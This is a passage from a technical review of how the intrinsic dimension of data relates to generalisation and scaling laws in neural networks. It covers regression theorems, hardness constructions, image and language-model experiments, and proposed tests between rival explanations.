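Neither study implies that a whole layer lies on a low-dimensional surface. The character count is one of many variables that a language model represents at the same time. Even a correct estimate of 30 dimensions for the whole layer would not show that one of them represents the character count.

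## What do theorems say about low dimension and generalisation?

A model generalises if it is accurate on new data from the same source as its training data. Most theorems on the subject concern regression. Each training example pairs an input x, such as an image, with a number y, which is the value of an unknown function f at x plus random noise. A method uses n examples to estimate f, and its error is the squared difference between the estimate and f, averaged over new inputs from the same distribution.

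If f could be any function, we could infer nothing about its values elsewhere from its values at the training inputs. The theorems therefore assume that f has some smoothness s. For s = 1, f changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved. For larger s, near each point, some polynomial of degree below s approximates f with an error of at most a constant times r^s at distance r from that point.

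If the inputs fill a D-dimensional space, the best possible worst-case error falls as

$$n^{-2s/(2s+D)}$$

This rate is far too slow for images. *Nonparametric Regression on Low-Dimensional Manifolds using Deep ReLU Networks* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) applies the formula to ImageNet images, which have 150,528 numbers each. For s = 1, reducing the typical error to 0.1 would take more than 10^150,528 examples, and ImageNet has about 1.2 million. But if the inputs lie on a d-dimensional manifold, several methods reach the same rate with D replaced by d.

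### Averaging over neighbours

The easiest case to follow is nearest-neighbour regression, which predicts f(x) by averaging the y values of the k training points closest to x. Kpotufe (2011), in *k-NN Regression Adapts to Local Intrinsic Dimension*, analysed it for s = 1. Noise in the k values contributes a squared error of about 1/k. The neighbours also lie some distance r away, where f has slightly different values, and this contributes about r². On a d-dimensional manifold, the ball that holds k of the n points has a radius of about (k/n)^(1/d), so the total error is roughly

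$$\frac{1}{k}+\left(\frac{k}{n}\right)^{2/d}$$

The total is smallest when the two terms are about equal, which happens at k = n^(2/(2+d)) and gives an error of about n^(−2/(2+d)). The ambient dimension does not appear in this rate because the distances between neighbours depend only on how the data spreads. Kpotufe also proved that no method can achieve a faster rate in the worst case.

The best k depends on d, which suggests estimating d first. Kpotufe avoided this because the optimal rate would require the exact dimension, and instead raised k until the noise term matched the squared distance to the kth neighbour. Bickel and Li (2007), in *Local polynomial regression on unknown manifolds*, estimated d with the MLE and used the estimate to choose how wide a region around each point to fit with a polynomial. In one test, 200 points had three coordinates that all depended on a single variable.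 The MLE gave a dimension of 1.02, and regression on all three coordinates was almost as accurate as regression on the underlying variable alone. Bickel and Li describe their calculations as "semi heuristic", but Liao, Maggioni and Vigogna (2021), in *Multiscale regression on unknown manifolds*, later gave a fast algorithm that provably reaches the optimal rate up to logarithmic factors.

None of this strictly requires a manifold. Kpotufe defines dimension by how fast the probability in a ball grows with its radius. The definition covers all small radii, but the proof of the error bound uses only radii down to about the distance of the kth neighbour. Data that fills the whole space but looks 20-dimensional at those distances therefore gets the same bound, at that sample size, as data that is 20-dimensional at every small scale. For this method, the dimension that matters is the one at a particular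 scale, which neighbour-based estimators also measure.

### Building a network from patches

Schmidt-Hieber (2019), in *Deep ReLU network approximation of functions on a manifold*, and Chen and colleagues proved the d-dimensional rate for deep networks, up to logarithmic factors. Their networks use the ReLU operation, which replaces negative values with zero. Both proofs construct a network that approximates f. In the version by Chen and colleagues, it works as follows:

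1. Cover the manifold with balls whose radius is less than half the reach. Within each ball, the manifold is flat enough that projecting it onto a tangent space gives every point its own d coordinates. A projection is linear, so one layer can compute it.
2. Compute the squared distance from the input to the centre of each ball to find out which patches contain it. Without this step, a point elsewhere on the manifold could project onto the wrong patch.
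3. On each patch, approximate f by polynomials on small d-dimensional cubes. Cubes of side h give an error of about h^s, and covering the patch takes about h^(−d) of them.
4. Multiply each polynomial by a weight that fades to zero outside its region, and add up the results. ReLU layers can approximate products because ab = ((a + b)² − (a − b)²)/4, and a sum of sawtooth functions approximates a square.

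An error of ε requires h = ε^(1/s), and so about W = ε^(−d/s) weights. Fitting W weights to n noisy examples adds a squared error of about W/n. Setting ε² equal to W/n gives a squared error of n^(−2s/(2s+d)). The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) has a shorter version of the approximation argument.

Nakada and Imaizumi (2019), in *Adaptive Approximation and Generalization of Deep Neural Network with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, cover the data directly with D-dimensional cubes. If the data's box-counting dimension is below d, about h^(−d) cubes of side h are enough. Their theorem therefore doesn't require a smooth manifold, and allows corners and even fractals such as the Koch curve, whose dimension is about 1.26. This makes it a better match for images, which may lie on surfaces with many corners.

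### How much the estimated dimension matters

Ignoring constants, halving the squared error requires multiplying the amount of data by

$$2^{\,1+d/(2s)}$$

For s = 1, this factor is 2,048 at d = 20 and about 2.1 million at d = 40. At D = 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, it is 2^1537, which has 463 digits. Replacing D by d therefore makes an impossible requirement possible to meet, though it remains severe.

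But d is in the exponent, so an error in the estimated dimension greatly changes the predicted amount of data. If an estimator returns 20 for a 40-dimensional manifold, the prediction is too small by a factor of 1,024. The next table applies the formula to published estimates. The MNIST and CIFAR-10 estimates come from Nakada and Imaizumi, who used 30,000 images from each dataset. The two ImageNet estimates are the value Pope and colleagues published for k = 3 and that value with the suspected double correction removed.

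| Data | Estimator | Dimension | Data factor, s = 1 | Data factor, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | MLE | 13.1 | 190 | 19 |
| MNIST | ESS | 29.4 | 53,000 | 330 |
| MNIST | lPCA | 37 | 740,000 | 1,200 |
| CIFAR-10 | lPCA | 9 | 45 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | MLE | 25.8 | 16,000 | 180 |
| CIFAR-10 | ESS | 28.0 | 33,000 | 260 |
| ImageNet | MLE, published | 26 | 16,000 | 180 |
| ImageNet | MLE, rescaled | 52 | 130 million | 16,000 |

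For MNIST, the choice of estimator changes the prediction by a factor of about 4,000. The problem is worst for high-dimensional data because, as Schulte and Rügamer stress, TwoNN and the MLE underestimate more as the true dimension grows. TwoNN returned about 40 for the 70-dimensional cube. With that estimate, the formula predicts a factor of about two million instead of the 69 billion it gives for the true dimension.

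Using the wrong dimension to choose the size of a network does much less harm. Suppose d is 40 and s is 1, but someone builds the network for d = 20, with n^(10/11) weights. Its squared approximation error is then about n^(−1/22), while the right size would give n^(−1/21). Halving the error takes 2^22 times the data instead of 2^21, which is only twice as much.

The factor in the table depends only on the ratio d/s, so smoothness matters as much as dimension. A function of smoothness 154 on the full 3,072-dimensional space would have about the same rate as one of smoothness 1 on a 20-dimensional manifold. Nobody knows s for a task such as recognising dogs, so even a perfect estimate of d would not determine the rate.

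Networks can learn at a fast rate even when the data does not have low dimension. Schmidt-Hieber gives an example in which f depends only on input coordinates that lie on a d-dimensional manifold, while the other coordinates fill a solid region. The data can then have the full dimension D, but the required number of weights still grows with the exponent d/s. Networks can also learn quickly if f is a composition of simpler functions that each depend on only a few variables.

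### Constants and sample sizes

The theorems describe how the error shrinks once n is large enough, and for d = 20 the n required can be very large. With s = 1 and a million examples, the best neighbourhood in Kpotufe's calculation has a radius of about 0.53 on a manifold whose width is about 1, so it is hardly local. Reducing the radius to 0.1 would require 10^22 examples.

The constants are also large, and they depend on the geometry. In Chen and colleagues' construction, the number of patches is proportional to the manifold's volume divided by the dth power of the patch radius. Halving the reach can therefore multiply the number of patches by 2^d, or about a million for d = 20. The exponent in Nakada and Imaizumi's bound does not depend on D, but the constant includes a factor of D^d, which is about 10^58 for images of 784 pixels and d = 20. A tighter proof might show that far fewer weights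 are enough, but this one guarantees nothing for a network of realistic size. Koulakis and Seibold complain more generally that such bounds are often too loose to be informative.

### The gap between an ideal fit and a trained network

The theorems for deep networks assume that one has found the network with the smallest training error among all networks of a given size. Schmidt-Hieber calls computing this network "extremely hard if not infeasible". In practice, people use gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps and may produce a different network.

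The prescribed networks also have unusually few nonzero weights, about n^(d/(2s+d)). For large n, this is fewer than the number of training examples, whereas many image classifiers have far more weights than examples. Choosing this number of weights requires knowing d and s in advance.

In *Training Neural Networks to be Locally Adaptive*, Banerjee and Sarkar (2026) remove the need to know d. For every new input, they train a small network on only that input's k nearest neighbours, choosing k from the data. They prove that this reaches the d-dimensional rate for smoothness s up to 1, apart from logarithmic factors. However, Kpotufe's plain average of neighbours already had nearly the same guarantee for s = 1, so the network does not improve the rate. The proof still assumes an ideal fit within each neighbourhood.

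There is some evidence that the gap matters. Banerjee and Sarkar cite a 2025 result by Liang and colleagues that the solutions at which gradient descent can settle stably in ReLU networks suffer from the curse of dimensionality, even though better networks exist. We therefore cannot assume that the optimistic theorems hold for trained networks.

### Manifolds on which learning is hard

In *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*, Kiani, Wang and Weber ask when an algorithm can learn f efficiently. They assume that f is a neural network with a fixed number of layers and that the data lies in the D-dimensional unit cube. Learning is efficient if the time and number of examples it needs grow at most polynomially in D and 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error.

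Learning is feasible if that many examples are enough to leave almost every point of the manifold close to one of them. An algorithm can then copy the answer of the nearest example, because f cannot change much over a short distance. Kiani and colleagues show that either of two conditions on the Ricci curvature, which controls how fast volume grows around a point, is sufficient for a fixed d:

- The curvature is at least some positive constant in every direction, as on a sphere of fixed radius. This keeps the manifold from extending very far.
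- The curvature may be negative but stays above a fixed limit, and the whole manifold lies within a distance of order log D from one of its points.

A third sufficient condition is a reach that grows faster than √D. Only nearly flat sheets with edges can satisfy it, because the cube fits into a ball of radius √D/2 and no closed manifold in a ball has a reach larger than the ball's radius. "Feasible" here still allows the number of examples to grow exponentially with d.

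For the hard case, Kiani and colleagues construct a curve, so d is only 1. The curve visits the corners of a D-dimensional cube in an order that changes one coordinate at a time. In three dimensions, one such order is 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100. The curve rounds off each corner with a circular arc. For a reach of 0.5, it visits all 2^D corners. A larger reach R requires repeating each bit about 4R² times, which leaves about D/(4R²) independent bits. With 784 coordinates, a reach of 2 still allows 2^49 corners, or about 560 trillion. The number of corners stays exponential in a power of D as long as the reach grows no faster than D^a for some a below 0.5.

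The function to learn is a parity, which is 1 if an odd number of the bits in a secret subset are 1, and 0 otherwise. A network with one hidden layer can compute it. At a random point on the curve, the first half of the bits are almost always exactly 0 or 1 and look like independent coin flips. Learning the parity on the curve is therefore about as hard as learning a parity of random bits.

Kiani and colleagues prove two hardness results for such curves:

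| | Statistical-query result | Cryptographic result |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms covered | Those that use the data only through approximate averages | All algorithms that run in polynomial time |
| Functions | Parities | Functions built from a pseudorandom generator |
| Unproved assumption | None | A certain type of pseudorandom generator exists |

The first result covers idealised versions of gradient descent, because a gradient is an average over the data, but other algorithms can do better. Without noise, each example gives a linear equation for the secret subset, and Gaussian elimination solves the equations once there are about as many examples as bits.

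The second result uses different functions to rule out such shortcuts. It assumes that one can stretch a short random string into a much longer string that no polynomial-time algorithm can reliably distinguish from random, even though each output bit depends on only a fixed number of input bits. A proof of this assumption would show that P differs from NP.

Neither result contradicts the rate of n^(−2/3) for a curve with s = 1, because the constant in that rate depends on the curve's length, which is exponential here. The volume must therefore be limited, as well as the dimension and the curvature.

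Experiments by Kiani and colleagues are consistent with this. On a ten-dimensional sphere, a network trained on 1,000 examples had a low test error whatever the ambient dimension. On the curve with a reach of 0.5, networks learned the parity only when the ambient dimension was small, even with three hidden layers and fresh examples at every step. The manifold of photographs is surely less pathological than this curve, but nobody knows its volume. Kiani and colleagues suspect that real data falls between the two cases, where learnability remains an open question.

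### Generative models and text

Theorems about inputs on a manifold do not apply directly to diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to recover clean images from noisy ones, which is a form of regression, but the noisy images fill all D dimensions. When the noise is small, the best guess for the clean image is close to the point on the manifold nearest the noisy image. Chen and colleagues mention a 2020 analysis by Cloninger and Klock of networks that learn functions of this nearest point. That setting is closer to the denoising problem.

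An ideal fit to the training data is also the wrong goal for these models, because they would then only reproduce the training images.

One limit that does carry over is the lower bound of about n^(−2/(2+d)) that Genovese and colleagues proved for the largest error in fitting manifolds to slightly noisy data. It applies to every method, including one that reconstructs the surface from a diffusion model's output. For d = 20, halving the largest error takes at least about 2,048 times the data in the worst case, and a diffusion model may converge more slowly than this. Without noise, smoother surfaces allow faster rates. Koulakis and Seibold cite a result by Aamari and Levrard in which the error shrinks roughly as n^(−m/d) for surfaces with m continuous derivatives, where m is at least 3.

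For transformers that process text, it is unclear what d should be. The theorems above concern plain ReLU networks with continuous inputs, and Kiani and colleagues note that discrete data such as language does not fit this geometry directly. A finite set of texts has an exact dimension of zero, so the formula gives an error of 1/n. That rate is right for learning a finite list of values only once the sample covers most of the list, and language models accept far too many inputs for any sample to come close. A useful theorem for text would need a dimension measured at the distances between actual training examples, and an assumption about how smoothly the correct answer varies over those distances.

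## Do experiments tie generalisation to low dimension?

The theorems predict that a network needs more examples when its inputs have a higher intrinsic dimension, and that the number of pixels hardly matters. Changing the dimension deliberately and training the same network again tests this better than comparing an easy data set with a hard one, because data sets that differ in dimension usually differ in other ways too.

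### Changing the dimension and retraining

Pope and colleagues used BigGAN to generate pictures of two dog breeds, basenjis and beagles, with 16, 32, 64 or 128 free inputs. They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, to tell the breeds apart. They trained each network until it fitted all of its training images, then measured its error on 1,700 new ones. The classifier needed more training images to reach the same error when the pictures were generated with more free inputs.

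To vary the ambient dimension instead, they kept 128 free inputs and resized the pictures to widths between 16 and 256 pixels. This had little or no effect on the number of images needed. Their method of enlarging a picture only copies existing pixels, so the experiment shows that redundant coordinates do no harm. It does not test the effect of the new detail that a sharper photograph would contain.

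*Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (2025) reports a similar result for two-layer networks trained by ordinary gradient descent, a case most of the theorems do not cover. The data lay on 20 lines in a space of 10, 50, 100 or 500 dimensions, and the error fell with sample size at nearly the same rate in all four. But dimension alone does not determine the rate. In a second experiment, with the dimension fixed at five, the rate changed with how much of the data lay near the boundary.

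Pope and colleagues also trained classifiers on their CIFAR-10 photographs with noise in 256 to 2,560 directions, and on pictures of letters in various fonts. They transformed the letters in up to four ways (scaling, shifting, rotating and shearing), and the MLE's estimate with k = 5 rose from 3.2 without transformations to 9.4 with all four. In both experiments, the number of training images needed mostly rose with the dimension.

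These experiments changed more than the dimension. Noise of the same strength in ten times as many directions has ten times the total variance, so it also hides more of the image. Extra generator inputs and extra transformations spread the images over a larger region, and they may bring images of different classes closer together. A useful control would keep the total variance fixed and change only the number of directions it is spread across.

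Pope and colleagues also compared only the order of the learning curves. The theorems predict the slopes of these curves, so the right order is much weaker confirmation than the right slopes would be. Under the worst-case formula for regression, halving the squared error for a target of smoothness 1 takes 512 times as much data in 16 dimensions and 2^65 times as much in 128.

### Comparing existing data sets

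For real images, Pope and colleagues trained classifiers on pairs of classes from MNIST, street-view house numbers, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, all resized to 32 by 32 pixels. The estimated dimension rose in that order, and the number of images needed generally rose with it. However, some of the curves crossed when there were few training images, and the gap between house numbers and CIFAR-10 was smaller than expected from their estimated dimensions.

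The number of classes also matters. With k = 20, the MLE gave a lower dimension for CIFAR-100 (23) than for CIFAR-10 (26), but the best accuracy at the time was also lower on CIFAR-100 (93.5%) than on CIFAR-10 (99.4%). CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes and a tenth as many images of each.

In *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, Konz and Mazurowski (2024) compared four datasets of ordinary images with seven of medical scans. They trained six networks on two-class tasks, using 500 to 1,750 images. Within both the ordinary and the medical datasets, error rose with estimated dimension. At the same dimension and sample size, however, the networks usually did much worse on the medical scans.

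They attribute this gap at least partly to label sharpness, which in a two-class task is one divided by the distance between the two closest images with different labels. It was typically about 2.5 times as high for the medical images. This makes sense, because a small tumour changes the label of a scan but leaves most of its pixels as they were. In the bound they use, the loss is proportional to

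$$K\,n^{-1/d}$$

where K is the label sharpness and n the number of training images. With 1,000 images, going from 10 to 20 dimensions raises this bound by 41%, while a sharpness 2.5 times as high raises it by 150%.

Label sharpness cannot fully explain Konz and Mazurowski's results. It multiplies the bound by the same factor at every dimension, so on a logarithmic scale it shifts the curve upwards without making it steeper. The measured curve for medical images was both higher and steeper, and they acknowledge that other factors may contribute. They had only eleven data sets, so training more networks on each adds little evidence about the effect of dimension.

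*Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) describes a regime in which the relation reverses, and regression networks with a higher last-layer dimension generalise better.

### From dimension to a scaling exponent

A scaling law describes how the loss, the quantity that training minimises, falls as a network or its training set grows. The loss is often proportional to N^(−α) over wide ranges of N, the number of parameters. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, proposed that the dimension of the data manifold determines the exponent α.

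Suppose a network divides a d-dimensional manifold into about N small cubes and fits the target separately in each. The side of each cube is then h = N^(−1/d). A ReLU network computes a function made of flat pieces, and a flat piece differs from a smooth function by about h² within a cube. The squared error is therefore

$$L\propto h^4=N^{-4/d}$$

which gives α = 4/d. The same exponent applies to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, once one subtracts the part that no model can remove. The formula agrees with the network construction in the theorems for a target of smoothness 2. A simpler target may allow faster progress, so Sharma and Kaplan treat 4/d as a lower bound that generic targets should roughly attain.

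They tested this with random "teacher" networks that had 2 to 19 inputs. "Student" networks of various sizes learned to imitate the teachers' outputs from unlimited data. The value of 4/α closely matched TwoNN's estimate for the students' last hidden layer, but both tended to be below the true number of inputs. For one six-input teacher, TwoNN gave 5.3 and 4/α was 4.9. TwoNN usually underestimates dimension, so the close match may be partly luck.

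The most informative teachers were sums of separate functions, such as one that added three functions of three inputs each. Its measured dimension was about nine, but the loss fell at the rate 4/d predicts for d = 3. The students had apparently learned each function separately. A high-dimensional data set can therefore be easy to learn from if the target splits into simple parts.

Underestimating d makes the predicted exponent too high. For example, TwoNN's estimate for the 70-dimensional cube would give an exponent of 0.10 instead of 0.057.

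Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, extended the argument to the amount of training data and showed when it applies. If the network's size stays fixed while the amount of data, n, grows, the gap between the loss and its final value shrinks in proportion to 1/n, whatever the dimension. The exponent depends on dimension only when the quantity being increased, whether data or network size, is what limits performance and the other is practically unlimited. In that regime, the exponents in their teacher-student experiments closely matched 4/d, where d is the dimension. They describe the relationship as less clear for standard image datasets.

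### Predictions for language models

For GPT-2 and similar models, the measured exponent α is about 0.076, so the lower bound on the dimension, 4/α, is about 53. Sharma and Kaplan estimated a dimension of at least 90 from the last tokens of 10,000 passages, which is consistent with the bound, as any estimate above 53 would be. From the 1,024 tokens of a single passage, they estimated a dimension of only about 7.

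Havrilla and Liao (2024), in *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks*, assumed a target function of smoothness 1 and derived scaling exponents of 2/d for parameters and 2/(2 + d) for data, where d is the intrinsic dimension of the data. They trained models with 125 million parameters on web text, computer code and simple stories, and observed data exponents between 0.10 and 0.15. The predicted exponents were within 0.02 of these values and mostly too high, as one would expect if the estimates of d were too low.

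However, their estimate of the dimension was very different from Sharma and Kaplan's. They applied the MLE to last-layer activations and got 15.6 for OpenWebText, a public stand-in for GPT-2's training data. The next table combines both formulas for the parameter exponent with both estimates.

| Formula | d = 15.6 | d = 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 4/d | 0.26 | 0.044 |
| 2/d | 0.13 | 0.022 |

The predictions differ by a factor of nearly 12, and the measured exponent of 0.076 falls within their range. An approximate match from one combination of formula and estimator is therefore weak evidence that dimension sets the exponent.

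The measured exponent is also uncertain. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) uses the relation d = 2/α to calculate the dimension of language from published scaling laws. It gets 26.3 from a 2020 study by Kaplan and colleagues and about 5.7 from a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues, and attributes the difference to insufficient training in the earlier study. Because this calculation assumes that the theory is right, it can't be used to test the theory.

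### Tests where the dimension is known or does not exist

Particle physics offers a better test because the laws of motion determine the dimension, so no estimator is needed. In *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates*, Bahl, Bresó-Pla and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict squared amplitudes, which determine how likely each outcome of a collision is. For a collision that produces m particles, the amplitude depends on 3m − 4 variables.

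Across eleven processes, the exponents fell as the number of particles rose. For a process with five variables, the exponent for training data was between 1.7 and 1.9, while 4/d is 0.8. For one with eight variables, it was 0.94, while 4/d is 0.5. The trend was therefore as predicted from dimension, but the exponents in these two cases were about twice the lower bound of 4/d. A target function of smoothness 4 would explain this, because its noise-free exponent is 8/d. For the process with eight variables, extrapolating from two small training runs correctly predicted that about 17,000 examples would reach a target precision, while using 4/d gave 560,000.

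The exponents fell short of the trend only for the two processes with just two outgoing particles. Bahl and colleagues suggest that sharp peaks in the amplitude are responsible. Both processes have two variables, but the one with the stronger peaks had the lower exponent, which also suggests that smoothness is a second influence.

*The Geometric Wall* (2026) separates the effects of dimension and curvature on the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders, networks that reconstruct data using only a few active units at a time. On artificial manifolds of seven or more dimensions, dimension alone explained 82% of the variation in how fast the error fell with network width, and curvature alone explained 9%. Curvature was the better predictor of the error that remained at the largest width. These results concern reconstruction, which requires a network to represent every direction in the data,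 whereas a classifier can ignore some directions.

Networks can also generalise when there is no manifold. Kam, Bessafi and Cadet (2026), in *Symmetry without a manifold*, trained small networks to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by a prime. In the known exact solution, the points representing the numbers are arranged so symmetrically that they all have the same ratio of neighbour distances, which leaves TwoNN's line fit undefined. In one trained network that answered all the held-out questions correctly, TwoNN estimated 68 dimensions for points with 64 coordinates.

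The loss in these networks fell exponentially with width, not as a power law. Changing the weight decay, a penalty on large weights, altered the rate by a factor of 47. These networks succeed because addition is regular, so good generalisation is not in itself evidence that the data has a low dimension.

### The dimension of a network's parameters

Two other quantities called intrinsic dimension describe a network's weights instead of its data. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues introduced one of them in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018). They started from random weights and let training change them only within a randomly chosen flat space. They raised the dimension of that space until the network reached 90% of its normal performance.

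On MNIST, a fully connected network with 199,210 weights needed about 750 dimensions, while a convolutional network needed about 290. Rearranging the pixels of every image in the same way raised the convolutional network's requirement to about 1,400. This rearrangement leaves all distances between images unchanged, so it cannot have changed the dimension of the data. The number of dimensions a network needs depends on how well the network suits the task.

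*Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) describes this number as a generalised codimension of the set of weights that solve the task. In three-dimensional space, a random plane often crosses a given curve, but a random line almost always misses it. The fewer constraints a solution has to satisfy, the fewer dimensions a random space needs to be likely to contain one.

In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) applied the method to language models already trained on large amounts of text. They adapted one of them, RoBERTa, to recognise paraphrases by varying only 200 parameters, and reached 90% of the performance of full training. This shows that the model needed little further change because of its earlier training, but not that the sentences lie on a 200-dimensional manifold.

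The other quantity is the fractal dimension of the path that the weights follow during training. Birdal, Lou and colleagues (2021), in *Intrinsic Dimension, Persistent Homology and Generalization in Neural Networks*, treated the weights at successive training steps as a cloud of points and estimated its dimension with persistent homology. They found that a lower dimension was associated with a smaller gap between training and test error.

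*On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization* (Tan and colleagues, 2024) found that training settings such as the learning rate confounded this correlation, and that the dimension failed to predict generalisation for networks that started from poor initial weights. Even a robust correlation would be weak evidence about the data manifold, because changing the learning rate can change the training path while the images stay the same. Konz and Mazurowski call such measures "completely different mathematical objects" from the dimension of data.

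### Rival explanations and how to test them

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) lists at least three distinct explanations for the scaling laws whose exponents depend on the data, and the manifold explanation is one of them. The experiments above are also consistent with several explanations of why some data sets need fewer examples.

The target may be smooth or may split into simple parts. Bahri and colleagues merged the classes of CIFAR-100 into broader categories and found no visible change in the exponent, while adding noise to CIFAR-10 images changed it strongly. They suggest that networks mainly learn the structure of the images, whatever the labels. But merging classes removes only some of the boundaries between them and leaves the rest as rough as before, so the experiment may not have changed the smoothness of the target. A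 better experiment would keep the images and replace their labels with functions of controlled smoothness.

One could also generate images from ten known factors, such as position, size and colour, and let the label depend on only two. If the network needed more examples as the other eight factors began to vary, the dimension of the images would matter in itself; otherwise, only the dimension of the relevant features would matter. Sharma and Kaplan define the data manifold as consisting only of those features, so their theory favours the second outcome. Estimates computed from pixels, such as those of Pope and colleagues, reflect all ten factors.

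Class separation could explain the dog experiment if basenjis and beagles become harder to tell apart as the number of generator inputs grows. To test this, one could discard the closest pairs of images from different breeds until the smallest distance between the breeds was the same for every number of inputs. If the difference in the number of training images needed then disappeared, separation would be the better explanation.

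The spectrum of the data, meaning how quickly the variance falls from one direction to the next, is harder to separate from dimension. Bahri and colleagues showed that in linear models, the loss falls as n^(−a) if the variance of the ith most important feature is proportional to i^(−1−a). They also showed that a is proportional to 1/d for typical smooth features on a d-dimensional manifold. Low dimension can therefore produce a favourable spectrum, but data that fills the whole space can have the same spectrum, and so the same exponent. According to *Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024), the exponents in such models also depend on other details of the data and the model.

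An experiment on deep networks could separate the effect of a curved low-dimensional surface from that of the covariance spectrum. One could generate Gaussian points with the same variances and correlations as a set of photographs, label both sets with the same teacher network, and train a student network on each. Similar learning curves would suggest that the surface adds little beyond the spectrum. If the student learned much faster from the photographs, the spectrum could not be the whole explanation.

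A rival theory for text does not require a manifold. *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) starts from two measured properties of a text collection. Correlations between tokens weaken with the distance t between them, roughly as t^(−β), and the remaining uncertainty about the next token falls towards a limit as the model sees more context, roughly as t^(−γ).

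With n training tokens, random fluctuations hide any correlation weaker than about n^(−1/2). A model can therefore learn to use context only up to a distance of about n^(1/(2β)). Substituting this distance into the formula for the remaining uncertainty gives a loss that falls towards its limit as

$$n^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

This prediction agreed well with the learning curves of small transformers trained on Wikipedia articles and on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. The formula has no adjustable parameters, but Cagnetta and colleagues had to measure γ from the losses of trained models, so the prediction is not fully independent of training. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) also derives scaling laws without a manifold, from how vocabulary and entropy grow with text length.

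Havrilla and Liao also used TinyStories, and their dimension-based prediction was close too. Good agreement on TinyStories therefore does not show which of the two theories is right. One could shuffle the sentences within each story, which would weaken the long-range correlations, and then measure β, γ and the dimension again. If the two formulas then predicted different exponents, training new models on the shuffled stories would show which prediction was correct.
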